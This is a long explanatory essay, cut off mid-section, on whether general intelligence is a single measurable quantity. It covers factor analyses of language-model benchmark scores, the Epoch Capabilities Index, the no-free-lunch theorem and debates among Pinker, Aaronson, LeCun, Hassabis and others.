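We can't tell from correlations between test scores which explanation is right, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone trying to improve a machine. If one cause lies behind every score, strengthening it raises them all. In Thomson's model, a developer could improve the 25 or so abilities that test A uses and test B does not. The machine's score on A would rise, its score on B would stay the same, and a factor that once summarised both scores would do so less accurately.

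### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They treat each model as a person taking the tests and each benchmark (a standard set of problems for AI systems) as a test.

The published version of an early analysis by Ilić and Gignac uses scores from March 2024 for 591 models on 12 tests, in subjects such as mathematics, history, law and common sense. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, far higher than in people, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading. They warn that the general factor may have been inflated because their tests were less varied than a full human test battery and included nothing on spatial ability.

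Newer analyses have also found a strong common factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but many scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models that had a score on each of five benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance in a dataset called WILD. Parallel analysis allowed up to three factors, and the researchers used three in their main experiments.

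The lowest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The analysis includes only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and fills in missing scores using those of similar models.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | One general, one narrower |
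| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | One |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | One |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% | One, and a borderline second |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Using only five tests raises Krakauer's figure, which comes from principal component analysis, while Haznitrama and colleagues' comes from factor analysis. The percentages also depend on the range of models tested. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size will correlate with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the correlation will mostly disappear among children of the same age. Similarly, almost any two benchmarks will correlate strongly in a sample that contains models from 2019 and 2025, because the later models are better at nearly everything.

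Krakauer tested how much this matters by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysing how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. With that trend removed, the average correlation between benchmarks was still 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%. So the common factor partly reflects general progress, but much of it remains among models of the same age.

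The common factor may be getting weaker, however. Krakauer's first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers pursuing different methods, such as training models to reason at length before answering. That is plausible, but with only seven models in each group, one or two unusual models could have a large effect on these percentages.

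### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ordinary factor analysis works best when every AI model has been tested on every benchmark, which rarely happens. The oldest models were never run on today's hard benchmarks, and few people run the newest ones on benchmarks that are now too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles these gaps by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles the one designers of human tests use to compare people who answered different questions.

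The central assumption is that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, following an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

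Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 in its high reasoning setting. They fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark about completing sentences sensibly, at 0 and its slope at 1. The table shows the scores the formula gives these models on WinoGrande and two invented benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0 | 1 | 83% | 93% |
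| Invented, medium | 2 | 3 | 23% | 88% |
| Invented, hard | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 2% |

The models' scores differ clearly on the medium benchmark but barely on the hard one, although the difference in capability is the same. This is why no single benchmark can track progress for long.

A computer estimates the difficulty of the other benchmarks from the scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts each model's score on each benchmark it took. It then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out any model that had taken three or fewer of the benchmarks.

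Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on benchmark X, a new model scores 50% on benchmark Z, and a third model scores 73% on X and 27% on Z. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model's capability is one unit above X's difficulty and one unit below Z's. Z is therefore two units harder than X, and the new model is two units more capable than the old one. We can also predict that the new model would score 88% on X. The actual fit combines many such links.

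The third model's particular strengths can distort this comparison. Suppose X tests programming, Z tests image interpretation, and the third model is unusually good at programming. X will then look too easy relative to Z, which exaggerates the gap between the old model and the new one, even though neither specialises in programming. Having many linking models helps, as long as they don't all share the same strengths.

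The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions the same, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI scales the published ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI is therefore at best an interval scale, and a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

The logistic curve does give equal intervals a definite meaning, because on any one benchmark, a step of a given size always multiplies the ratio of correct to incorrect answers by the same amount. On the medium benchmark above, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the ratio by about 23, and another step of the same size would do so again.

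But this meaning comes from the choice of curve. We could stretch the top of the scale, redraw every benchmark's curve to match, and get exactly the same predictions with different distances between the models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that in both cases the modelling assumptions determine the intervals. The scores support the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

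The ECI is also relative in a way that universal intelligence is not. New results can slightly change a model's value even if nobody has retested it. The choice of benchmarks also affects the values. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing the questions.

### How well one number fits, and what remains

Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula predicts with the actual scores. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Because the formula was fitted to these same scores, its predictions of new scores would probably be somewhat worse.

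Predicting something outside the fit is a more demanding test of the capability estimates. They accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete. The median for individual benchmarks was 62%. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks produces a more informative number than most single benchmarks do.

On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted from a single score, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

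Epoch AI found the same contrast in its component analysis. The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks of office work and computer use, and negative weights to some in vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 had the lowest value. The component was only borderline significant, but it is easier to believe because it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming and similar work.

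Krakauer goes further and argues that, apart from the general factor, models trade performance in one area for performance in another. After subtracting the first component, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 among the remaining parts of the scores. But the subtraction would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. The component weights the five tests almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, and if some are positive, others must be negative. With equal weights and equally variable remainders, the average correlation would be exactly −0.25.

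Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated after the subtraction, as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks, which suggests two clusters of skills. The most negative correlation, −0.80, was between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, but that pair's correlation was +0.47 when Krakauer removed only the effect of release date. A model that is strong in one cluster is still usually strong in the other.

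Epoch now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one. A model might score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Ho and colleagues say a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they defend it as a simple approximation that predicts well.

### Why AI models' scores might rise together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on many separate abilities. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, and developers have the money to work on all the abilities.

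Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every improvement automatically carried over to other areas. It is not conclusive, because training on specialised tasks might also improve performance on other tasks.

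The common factor may also come from how developers build models. Most language models use similar methods and learn from overlapping internet text. This text covers almost every subject, so a larger model that learns from more of it will tend to improve at history, law and programming together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between this factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns during training. The factor could partly measure how much training a model has had. It would still be useful for comparing language models, but we couldn't assume that it applies to a person or a chess program, because they acquired their abilities in other ways.

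Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and some train their models to do well on those benchmarks. No one designs people to do well on IQ tests in this way. Epoch warns that such training can lead the ECI to overestimate some models, particularly those that anyone can download. Developers may also report only their best results. Epoch reduces this risk by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but that doesn't help if a model was trained to do well on the benchmark itself.

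One way to tell the deep world from the contingent one is to check whether scores on a test that developers haven't aimed at follow the common factor. Epoch AI suggests this but notes that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training. In a small example, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten recent models. The combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which supports a common factor. But one of the three tests was a pattern puzzle that psychologists consider a central test of human reasoning, and scores on its picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same average.

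The models also had difficulty with different things than people did. They generally did better when the tests used text instead of pictures, while people did better on the pattern puzzle when it used pictures. When Haznitrama and colleagues compared which conditions were hard for each model and for people, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. The samples are tiny, with ten models and no more than 11 people in the new human tests. But the results show why we can't simply add people to a scale fitted to language models, since that scale is based on the assumption that a harder test is harder for everyone.

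### Whether benchmark scores match what users prefer

A number could predict benchmark scores well and still be of little help to users choosing a model. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. The two orders differed considerably. The ARC-AGI results also didn't carry over reliably to practical tasks such as extracting names from a text.

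This objection is stronger against treating ARC-AGI as a measure of general intelligence than against the common factor. ARC-AGI is one kind of test, and researchers combine dozens of benchmarks because any one of them can be unrepresentative. People's votes don't measure capability alone either. A voter may prefer an answer because it is friendlier or better laid out, and may not notice that it is wrong.

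Dhar and colleagues would rather measure generality directly, as a model's average performance over a broad range of tasks, without assuming that an underlying trait called intelligence produces it. The averages would be just as useful for choosing a model. But we would give up the expectation that a model with a high average will do well on a kind of task nobody has tried. The factor analyses support that expectation only for tasks that resemble those already in the data.

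## The view that general intelligence is not a single quantity

One can accept that scores on many tests rise and fall together and still deny that general intelligence is a quantity. Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people, but thinks "general intelligence" is meaningless when applied to a machine. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks even people don't have general intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think it is real, but that nobody can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. An argument that refutes one of these views may not refute the others.

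### As many intelligences as goals

Pinker makes this argument in an essay published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He writes that intelligence, if we think of it as a mechanism instead of magic, is something like "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a strategy is intelligent therefore depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that is smart under professional rules can be stupid under college rules.

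Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, because goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent and must be built in by an engineer or natural selection, and because no physical system can foresee everything in its world. On this view, AI will bring a series of better gadgets, and there is no reason to care whether the best driving program would also be good at babysitting.

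Pinker's definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, except that they also average over environments. Pinker also claims that no logician has outlined what general intelligence would consist of. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is such an outline, although a sceptic could raise many objections to its dependence on a reference machine.

Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, made what seems the best direct reply. In the basketball example, different rules call for different strategies, but the same player can work out a strategy for each set of rules. A chess program likewise plays different moves in different positions, and we don't say that it has as many chess skills as there are positions. So we can't infer from the number of goals and environments whether an agent needs one mechanism, a few or thousands to deal with them.

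Aaronson replied with an example instead of a definition. He described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, such an AI is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan and the novelist Jane Austen, with thousands of copies working together. Almost anyone would call this superintelligence, so the concept makes sense even if nobody can define it.

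We can make this argument without a scale. The fast Einstein can do anything the original could, and sooner, so we can rank him above the original without weighing one ability against another. For the same reason, the example doesn't support a scale. We can't use it to determine whether a fast Einstein is more intelligent than a fast Austen, or by how much either surpasses an ordinary person.

### Whether a faster Einstein would be enough

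Pinker answered that in many areas Einstein was not brilliant. Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and he proposed a world government as the remedy for the threat of nuclear war. Pinker argued that speeding him up would only produce such opinions faster.

Pinker next argues that a thousandfold increase in speed makes little difference to the search for scientific theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose we write theories as strings of bits, so that each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A scientist who could check every theory of up to 40 bits in a lifetime could, at a thousand times the speed, check every theory of up to about 50 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the true theory is 200 bits long, neither speed would be enough to find it. Real scientists succeed because they look in the tiny part of the space where true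 theories are likely to be, which depends on how well they think as well as how fast.

Aaronson objected that this changes the example. The simulated Einstein already has all of the real Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before we speed it up. Aaronson chose a copy of a real person to avoid assuming any ability that might be impossible. Einstein at his peak, given a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, might still have achieved little more than he did in one lifetime, but Aaronson calls that a radical position that needs its own argument.

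Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data at a pace that faster thinking can't change. Suppose a discovery takes a year of thought and a year of experiments. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, it takes just under nine hours, but the experiments still take a year, so the discovery comes only about twice as fast.

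How much this matters depends on how often scientists already have the data they need. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, pointed out that special relativity rests on Newtonian mechanics and classical electromagnetism, which physicists had by 1862. A fast enough thinker could have found it 43 years early without new experiments. That may well be right, but we only know the problem was worth working on because Einstein solved it.

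The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that speed has much to do with genius. A mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms would probably write thousands of mediocre papers if he were made a thousand times faster. Yet Einstein was not a thousand times more intelligent than this man, and might not even have beaten him on an IQ test. Davis also saw little reason to think that the qualities that made Austen exceptional had anything in common with Ramanujan's. Because Austen wrote from a lifetime of experience, a simulation of her that produced *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes might not go on to write *Emma*.

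Aaronson asked Davis to suppose that an AI did write *Emma*, and then a thousand more novels that a jury of literary scholars judged at least as good. If Davis accepted this as possible but still wouldn't call it superintelligence, Aaronson argued, they disagreed only about a word. Davis thought the word mattered, because he considered it a harmful mistake to treat intelligence as a scalar quantity with geniuses at the top. On that narrower question Davis has the stronger argument, because Aaronson's examples don't require Austen and Ramanujan to have had more of the same quantity.

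A month later Pinker compared superintelligence to the powers of Superman. He argued that the list of powers, such as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, comes from human imagination, and that no single kind of physiology produces them all, though anyone would recognise a being that had them. Aaronson replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic might reasonably doubt that one machine would do all of these things, but would be wrong, because a general-purpose computer can run a program for each.

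Both analogies are fair, since X-ray vision and flight need different machinery, but one processor can handle both music and calendars. We can only find out which case intelligence resembles by building machines and seeing whether the same methods produce many abilities.

### What has happened since 2022

Several of Pinker's remarks were about the AI of the time and are now dated. He wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. He also doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders critics had found in smaller ones, and expected self-driving cars to take years, if not decades, to surpass human drivers.

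OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. People now routinely use language models to write emails and articles. Lawyers use them to write briefs, some of which have cited cases the model invented. Language models have produced original mathematical proofs, which Aaronson had listed among the things to watch for by the end of the decade. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities.

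The prediction of separate gadgets fits language models poorly, since the same model can draft a letter, write a program and attempt a proof. It fits self-driving cars better, since progress there came largely from years of engineering aimed specifically at driving. Pinker's conceptual claim survives in a weaker form, because one product with many abilities may still contain many mechanisms, as in the "contingent" world that Epoch AI describes.

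### LeCun's claim that people are specialists

LeCun challenges the idea of general intelligence by denying that humans, its standard example, are general. In LeCun's view, people seem general to themselves because they judge by the problems they can think of. "We're general in all of the problems that we can imagine," LeCun said in a podcast quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), adding that there are many problems we cannot imagine.

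In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by James Manyika, LeCun uses his favourite evidence, chess, and remarks that a $30 gadget can beat most people at it. Playing well requires exploring many branching sequences of moves, and people are too slow at this and can't hold enough positions in memory. People also once calculated tables of logarithms for a living, which computers now do much better. Evolution gave us the abilities that helped our species survive, such as seeing, walking and dealing with other people.

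In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, apply the argument to Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

These examples show that human ability is very uneven, but they don't show that we are unaware of our weaknesses. People invented chess, noticed that they were bad at calculating moves and built machines to do it. The claim about unimaginable problems is very hard to test. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* states that all the problems we can imagine are problems we can imagine. That is certainly true, but it doesn't establish how many other problems there are or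 whether any of them matter.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. In theory, such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

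Being able to run any program is too weak a test of general intelligence. A home computer from the 1980s could do so with enough memory and time, and nobody thinks it had general intelligence. A machine may be able to run the program that solves a problem but be unable to find that program.

Hassabis's other, better argument is that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. If evolution had made us the specialists LeCun describes, it would be surprising that we can do so much our ancestors never needed to do.

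Goldfeder and colleagues respond that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Simple arithmetic supports their claim. A rule that sorts patients into two groups using 50 yes-or-no symptoms must cover 2⁵⁰ combinations of symptoms, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and may assign each combination to either group. Most such rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising a quadrillion separate answers, which no person could do.

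But no machine of reasonable size could do it either, and no doctor would want to. Almost all the problems people can't learn are arbitrary tables like these. "General" normally means good at many of the problems that have some structure and that someone might care about, and people do much better by that standard.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

LeCun and Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns agents that search for something by examining points in a finite set. Each point has a value from another finite set, and a function f gives the value of every point. The agent looks at m different points, never the same one twice, and uses the values it has seen to choose where to look next. For any two such search methods a and b, and for any sequence of values y₁, …, yₘ, the theorem states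 that

Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, a) = Σ P(y₁, …, yₘ | f, b)

where both sums run over every possible function f. P is the probability that the method sees exactly those values in that order. So if every function counts equally, all methods see each sequence equally often, and they tie on any score that depends only on the values they see. An earlier result by Wolpert says much the same about learning: averaged equally over all functions, every method is equally good at predicting the values of points it hasn't seen.

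We can check a small case by hand. Three shops may or may not have toilet paper, and a shopping agent has time to phone two of them. One agent, the fixed caller, always calls shop 1 and then shop 2. Another, the flexible caller, calls shop 2 first, then shop 3 if shop 2 has stock or shop 1 if it doesn't. The table lists the answers each agent hears, in order.

| Shops with stock | Fixed caller | Flexible caller |
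|---|---|---|
| None | no, no | no, no |
| 3 | no, no | no, no |
| 2 | no, yes | yes, no |
| 2 and 3 | no, yes | yes, yes |
| 1 | yes, no | no, yes |
| 1 and 3 | yes, no | no, yes |
| 1 and 2 | yes, yes | yes, no |
| All three | yes, yes | yes, yes |

In both columns, each of the four possible pairs of answers appears twice. Each agent therefore hears "yes" eight times in total, and would do so however it chose the second shop.

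Suppose shops 2 and 3 get their stock from the same warehouse, so either both have toilet paper or neither does. Only four rows of the table remain possible: no shop has stock, only shops 2 and 3 do, only shop 1 does, or all three do. In these rows the fixed caller finds stock four times and the flexible caller five times. The flexible caller does better because it treats a "yes" from shop 2 as a sign that shop 3 will have stock too. In the other four rows, where only one of shops 2 and 3 has stock, this habit gives it one success fewer than the fixed caller, so their totals over all eight rows are equal.

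Counting all eight rows equally amounts to assuming that each shop's stock depends on a separate coin toss, so learning about one shop gives the agent no information about another. The theorem's average over all functions likewise amounts to assuming that experience gives no information about anything unseen, so no agent can be better than another at learning from experience.

We don't live in such a world. Shops share warehouses, and bread that fed us yesterday will probably feed us today. The theorem allows one agent to be better than another across all the problems our world is likely to produce. It does show that an agent needs some assumptions about its problems to do well at them. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point in one passage, and Hassabis accepts it. But an assumption can be very broad, such as that simple patterns are likely to continue, and an agent that relies on it can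 still be good at many things.

The theorem is also not a good reason to reject Legg and Hutter's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible because of it. Universal intelligence gives environments different weights and doesn't require any agent to succeed in all of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They describe this as another way of framing the theorem, but it is a separate argument, since the theorem would hold even for agents with unlimited energy. It also assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, which is not always true, since learning to read helps with nearly every other subject. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share some structure, but point out that it can do harm when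 the tasks compete for the system's capacity.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this kind of intelligence if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They argue that a catalogue of skills would be no use for measuring progress because the skills one could test are endless.

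Some proponents of this view don't expect a single model to be best at everything. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers concentrated on that problem, and it would probably be worse at it if it also had to fold laundry. If a system does cover many tasks, they expect it to consist of specialised parts. It is plausible that the very best performance on a given task requires specialisation. But below that level, some systems can still be better than others across many tasks, and factor analyses of language models found that those better at one kind of test were usually better at the others.

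Learning speed doesn't give us a single scale either. Suppose one system learns a new board game in an hour and a new language in a year, while another takes a day for the game and a month for the language. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much games and languages matter. Goldfeder and colleagues leave this open. They say a task outside the human range must have utility to count, and they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions of utility without choosing one.

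Even without those weights, we would recognise a system that could outdo people at everything people do. Most researchers would call that system AGI, whatever term Goldfeder and colleagues prefer. LeCun tells Manyika that machines will without question be as intelligent as humans in all domains one day, but adds, "it's the word *general* that I just don't agree with." A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* suggests that the reasonable version of LeCun's position is purely a complaint about terminology.

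That is nearly right, but calling human intelligence "general" does have consequences. People who think human intelligence is general tend to treat it as a point on the scale that every machine has to pass. If it is instead one uneven profile of abilities among many, a machine may be far ahead of us in some areas and far behind in others for a long time.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop this last idea while accepting that general intelligence exists. They define it much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. People have a lot of it, apes have some despite being bad at spelling, and a chess program has little. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model, in which AI advances along a single scale from narrow systems through human-level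 intelligence to superintelligence.

To place systems on a single scale of general intelligence, someone would have to divide all thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure performance on each, and choose a formula for combining the results into one number. Someone else could make different choices at every step, with equally good reasons, and get a very different number.

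The rule for combining scores is arbitrary too, as well as the weights. The three shopping agents from earlier scored 90, 50 and 60 (A), 70, 40 and 60 (B), and 30, 90 and 70 (C). By plain average, C comes second with 63.3 and B comes last with 56.7. But someone might reasonably judge a shopper by its weakest skill, since low prices are little help to a household that has run out of basic supplies. By that rule, B comes second with 40 and C comes last with 30, even though all three tasks still count equally.

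The list of tasks is also open to dispute. Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to make computers do it. Leaving vision out of general intelligence ignores much of what human brains do, but including it means weighing it against solving verbal puzzles, and it is not obvious that the two belong together.

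One reply with some force is the point made earlier about g, that the choice of weights matters less when abilities rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single number loses a great deal of information only to the extent that correlations are weak, and they follow the psychologist Howard Gardner in thinking that they are weak in people. But human mental tests correlate at nearly 0.5 on average, and language models' benchmark scores correlate more strongly. Still, a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance in one test unexplained by the other, so both positions are defensible.

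The other reply is that we use arbitrary composites all the time. The inflation figure depends on which basket of goods statisticians choose, but nobody concludes from this that prices don't rise. This supports using an index more than it supports the linear model. Statistical offices publish their baskets, whereas people who say one machine is smarter than another rarely say which tasks they have in mind.

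Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that are rare in people. They borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea that AI might surpass humans in important ways without going through a humanlike stage. Someone who starts worrying about superintelligence only when a machine resembles an ordinary person could therefore start too late.

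They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages over machines as long as their architectures differ. That doesn't follow, because different designs will likely make the gaps in performance vary from task to task, but every gap could still favour the machine. A pocket calculator, for example, works quite differently from a brain, and no one has an advantage over it in multiplication.

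### How to read odd failures and high scores

Image classifiers, programs that label what is in a picture, provide some of the clearest examples of failures that seem strange to people. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and the program will assign the wrong label with high confidence. Some critics conclude that these programs have never learned what the labels mean. That conclusion can seem reasonable if intelligence is measured on a single scale, because a system that makes a mistake no person would make seems to belong well below people.

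Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation in 2019. They altered pictures so that a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new classifier still recognised unaltered pictures far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish one kind of object from another, even though people can't see them.

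Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that such a failure shows a blind spot but doesn't, on its own, show anything about the system's general level of intelligence. People see movement in still pictures and misjudge the lengths of lines, but nobody treats these illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

The same reasoning applies to success. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have human-level general intelligence, because a machine may lack the abilities that accompany a high score in people.

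In the 2022 essay, Pinker usefully distinguished the cognitive science question of whether a model thinks the way people do from the engineering question of whether it can do a job. A bizarre mistake is often good evidence that a model doesn't think the way people do, because it suggests that the model also reached its correct answers by an unfamiliar route. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the job.

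Taken too far, the idea of "strange intelligence" could excuse any failure. One blunder is weak evidence about a system's general ability, but failures across many unrelated tasks do show that the ability is limited. For some purposes, the general level does not matter. For example, a car that mistakes a child for a shadow once in a thousand trips is unsafe, however well it plans its route.

### Whether intelligence belongs to individuals at all

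The 2022 paper *Extended Intelligence* challenges the assumptions that intelligence belongs to an individual, that it is general, and that we can compare how much of it different agents have. It starts from the idea that intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks successfully. An agent's performance usually changes when its context changes, meaning its surroundings, tools, language and companions. The paper concludes that the disposition belongs to the agent and its context together, that it is tied to particular tasks, and that two agents in different contexts have no common measure.

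Chilson and Schwitzgebel give examples that fit this argument, though they use them for a different purpose. Almost all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. A computer running a language model can do nothing in a desert without a power supply. Taking either failure as a sign of low intelligence would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how well we echolocate.

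The argument also weakens Hassabis's best point. Thousands of engineers designed the Boeing 747, using textbooks, wind tunnels and several centuries of physics. A person 20,000 years ago had the same kind of brain and could not have begun. The aircraft is good evidence that people working together, with writing and tools, can solve a wide range of problems, but it is much weaker evidence of what one brain can do alone.

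Agents still have abilities of their own, even though their results depend on context. How much of a salt dissolves depends on the temperature of the water, but we still regard solubility as a property of the salt. To compare two salts, we put them in the same water at the same temperature. Similarly, we can test two agents in the same context and attribute the difference in results to the agents.

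How agents rank in intelligence may depend on the context we choose. At 20 degrees Celsius, water dissolves more table salt than saltpetre, while at 40 degrees it dissolves more saltpetre. Which is more soluble depends on the temperature, but there is a definite answer at each temperature. Comparisons of intelligence may often work the same way. If so, anyone who claims that one agent is more intelligent than another has to state the conditions.

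This reply requires a context that both agents can share, and very different agents may not have one. We can give two chatbots the same questions through the same text channel, but there is no neutral place to test a person against a dolphin, because a test in the sea favours the dolphin and a test on land favours the person.

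## The view that intelligence can be ranked only in part

Few people would hesitate to rank a person above a chimpanzee in intelligence, but it may be impossible to rank a person against a dolphin. On the middle view, which accepts only partial rankings, both judgments are right. The difficulty is explaining why some pairs can be clearly ranked.

### Comparison before measurement

Wang calls comparison "more fundamental than measurement". He would first establish which systems surpass which, and derive numbers from the results only if someone needs them. The Mohs scale similarly ranked minerals by hardness before hardness had a unit.

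Wang's reasoning program, NARS, illustrates how we can compare systems without a score. If one version of NARS has all the inference rules of another plus a few more, and is otherwise identical, Wang would call it more intelligent without running a test, because it can adapt to its environment in more complicated ways. Other design changes, such as giving one input channel a larger share of the program's resources, help with some tasks and hurt with others. Wang describes the results as versions with different "personalities", each suited to different environments.

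Systems can also be hard to compare because their designers had different aims. One team may want to reproduce the structure of the brain, while another wants a program that solves hard problems by any method. We can ask which system is better at a particular job, but Wang thinks this only compares their skills, and that it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

Wang proposes an IQ equal to the percentage of other systems that a system surpasses, but this measure works poorly if many pairs of systems can't be ranked. Of the three shopping agents, A dominates B, and C is incomparable with both. If we count every other agent, A gets 50 while B and C both get 0, even though C is the best at two of the three tasks. If we count only comparable agents, A gets 100, B gets 0 and C gets no score.

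### People and chimpanzees

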